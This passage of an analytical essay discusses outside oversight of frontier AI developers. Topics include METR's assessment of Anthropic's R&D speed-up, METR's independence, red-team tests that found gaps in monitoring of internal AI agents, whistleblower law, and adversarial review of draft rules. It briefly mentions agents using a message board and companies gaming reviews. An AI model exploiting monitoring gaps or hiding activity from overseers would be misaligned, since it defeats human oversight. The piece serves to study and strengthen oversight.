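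Readers can still check part of the argument. Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios of 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration. The scores of unreleased models make the case for lasting acceleration much stronger, but outsiders can't test those models, and METR didn't test them either because it worked from records and interviews. Readers also can't check METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

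Access was most clearly useful when METR compared the public and private versions of the same document. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to two.

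In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't show whether METR's review influenced the decision.

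Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but a company that can cancel a check partway through could do so to hide one.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member disclosed that they had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. A colleague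 without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

METR's record is better than this suggests. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment for the assessment, and METR says it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

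The terms of access have also improved. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the review, although it made no redactions. That month, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

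Gyges is right about authority, though. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's published criticisms show that it will question Anthropic's reasoning, but not what would happen if it found something that required Anthropic to stop selling a model. A legal right of access would remove this pressure, but someone would have to decide which evaluators deserve the right and who is liable if they leak confidential information.

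After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also said that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The 2026 assessment went much deeper and had some of the access that Brundage and colleagues expect at level 2. But level 2 auditors would also rerun a sample of the company's tests, which METR couldn't do because it lacked access to the unreleased models.

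### Outside tests of monitoring

Evaluators can also attack a developer's monitoring, with permission, to see what it misses. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In July, it ran its ExploitGym tests without the monitors that read models' reasoning.

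Such tests take little staff time for what they find. The work at OpenAI took two people three weeks. A similar test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 took one person three weeks and also found new weaknesses. But three weeks of testing can't show how many weaknesses remain, and a developer may fix only the specific problems in the report. A second test by different people would show whether the fixes work more generally. Running the improved monitoring takes more resources than testing it, because it uses computing power and produces false alarms that staff must review.

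### Protection for employees who report problems

Employees often know about problems that an auditor would never think to ask about. If 50 people know about a hidden training run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 92%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but employees influence each other, so one person's silence can lead others to stay silent. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but the company's written reports left out the dragging.

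California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting problems to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

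This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The OpenAI team that noticed agents using a message board in late May 2026 might not have qualified. Its members would also have needed grounds to connect the message board to a catastrophe on the scale the law specifies. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but only when they report suspected violations of the law.

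In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a wider group, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, and lets them go straight to the authorities. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without being unlawful. An employee who reported that a developer had arranged its training runs just to stay below the compute threshold might therefore be protected. Someone who reported careless tests of a model built only for research might not, because the Act exempts such models.

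California's rules took effect in January 2026 and the European ones in August, so courts have had little time to test either. The laws place little burden on companies that don't retaliate, beyond the time spent investigating mistaken reports. But an employee who loses a job may wait years for compensation and struggle to find work at the few other frontier developers. For the highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who reveal hidden computing use. Bounties would offset some of the personal risk but also attract weak claims.

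### Looking for loopholes in draft rules

Legislators can also look for loopholes before a rule takes effect. In an adversarial review, lawyers or engineers play the role of a company that wants to comply in name only. They receive the draft and a goal, such as using a hiring tool without an audit, and look for the easiest way to achieve the goal while satisfying the wording. The drafters then revise the rule and the reviewers try again. A reviewer of New York City's hiring rules might quickly have suggested giving the software's score slightly less weight than interviews, which avoids the audit without changing the software.

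Researchers have used this approach on technical rules. Luck and colleagues, for example, took the part of a dishonest provider to find weaknesses in published schemes for certifying models. Sadler and Sherburn's experiment, in which lawyers planted flaws in real legislation, suggests a way to measure how thorough a review is. Suppose drafters plant 10 flaws in a bill, and reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, then

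estimated genuine flaws = 12 ÷ (8/10) = 15

and about three remain. At the 10% detection rate of the best AI model in that experiment, every genuine flaw it found would suggest about nine more that it had missed, though current models may do much better.

A review like this might take a few lawyers several weeks, which is much less work than amending a law. It can fail if the reviewers don't know the industry, or if they are insiders who keep the best loophole for their clients. Closing every loophole can also make a rule so long or broad that it burdens companies nobody meant to cover. For example, if New York City required an audit of any software that ranks applicants, the rule would cover a spreadsheet that sorts them by years of experience.

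### How much to publish about a check

Publishing how a check works helps companies prepare for it, but it also helps critics improve it. Volkswagen's software could recognise the emissions test because the government had published the driving pattern. Luck and colleagues could find the flaws in certification schemes only because the designers had published the schemes.

Cryptographers have a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In an audit, the equivalent of the key is the particular questions, road routes or inspection dates. A regulator can publish its method and pass mark, keep those details secret until the test is over, and then release them so that others can check the result. The drawback is that the regulator needs new ones for every round.

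This doesn't solve the problem with METR's assessment, where the secret material was the evidence itself. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field isn't ready to rely on confidential verification, because no one has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Investors can rely on a financial auditor who has seen private accounts partly because accounting standards limit how the auditor may interpret them. METR had no such standard, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

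More people could see the evidence without all of it becoming public. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A second team of evaluators could also examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own estimate. If the second team's figure was also close to two, readers would have more reason to trust the first. If it was 1.2, they would know the conclusion depended heavily on who interpreted the evidence. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a second team would add only a handful of people.
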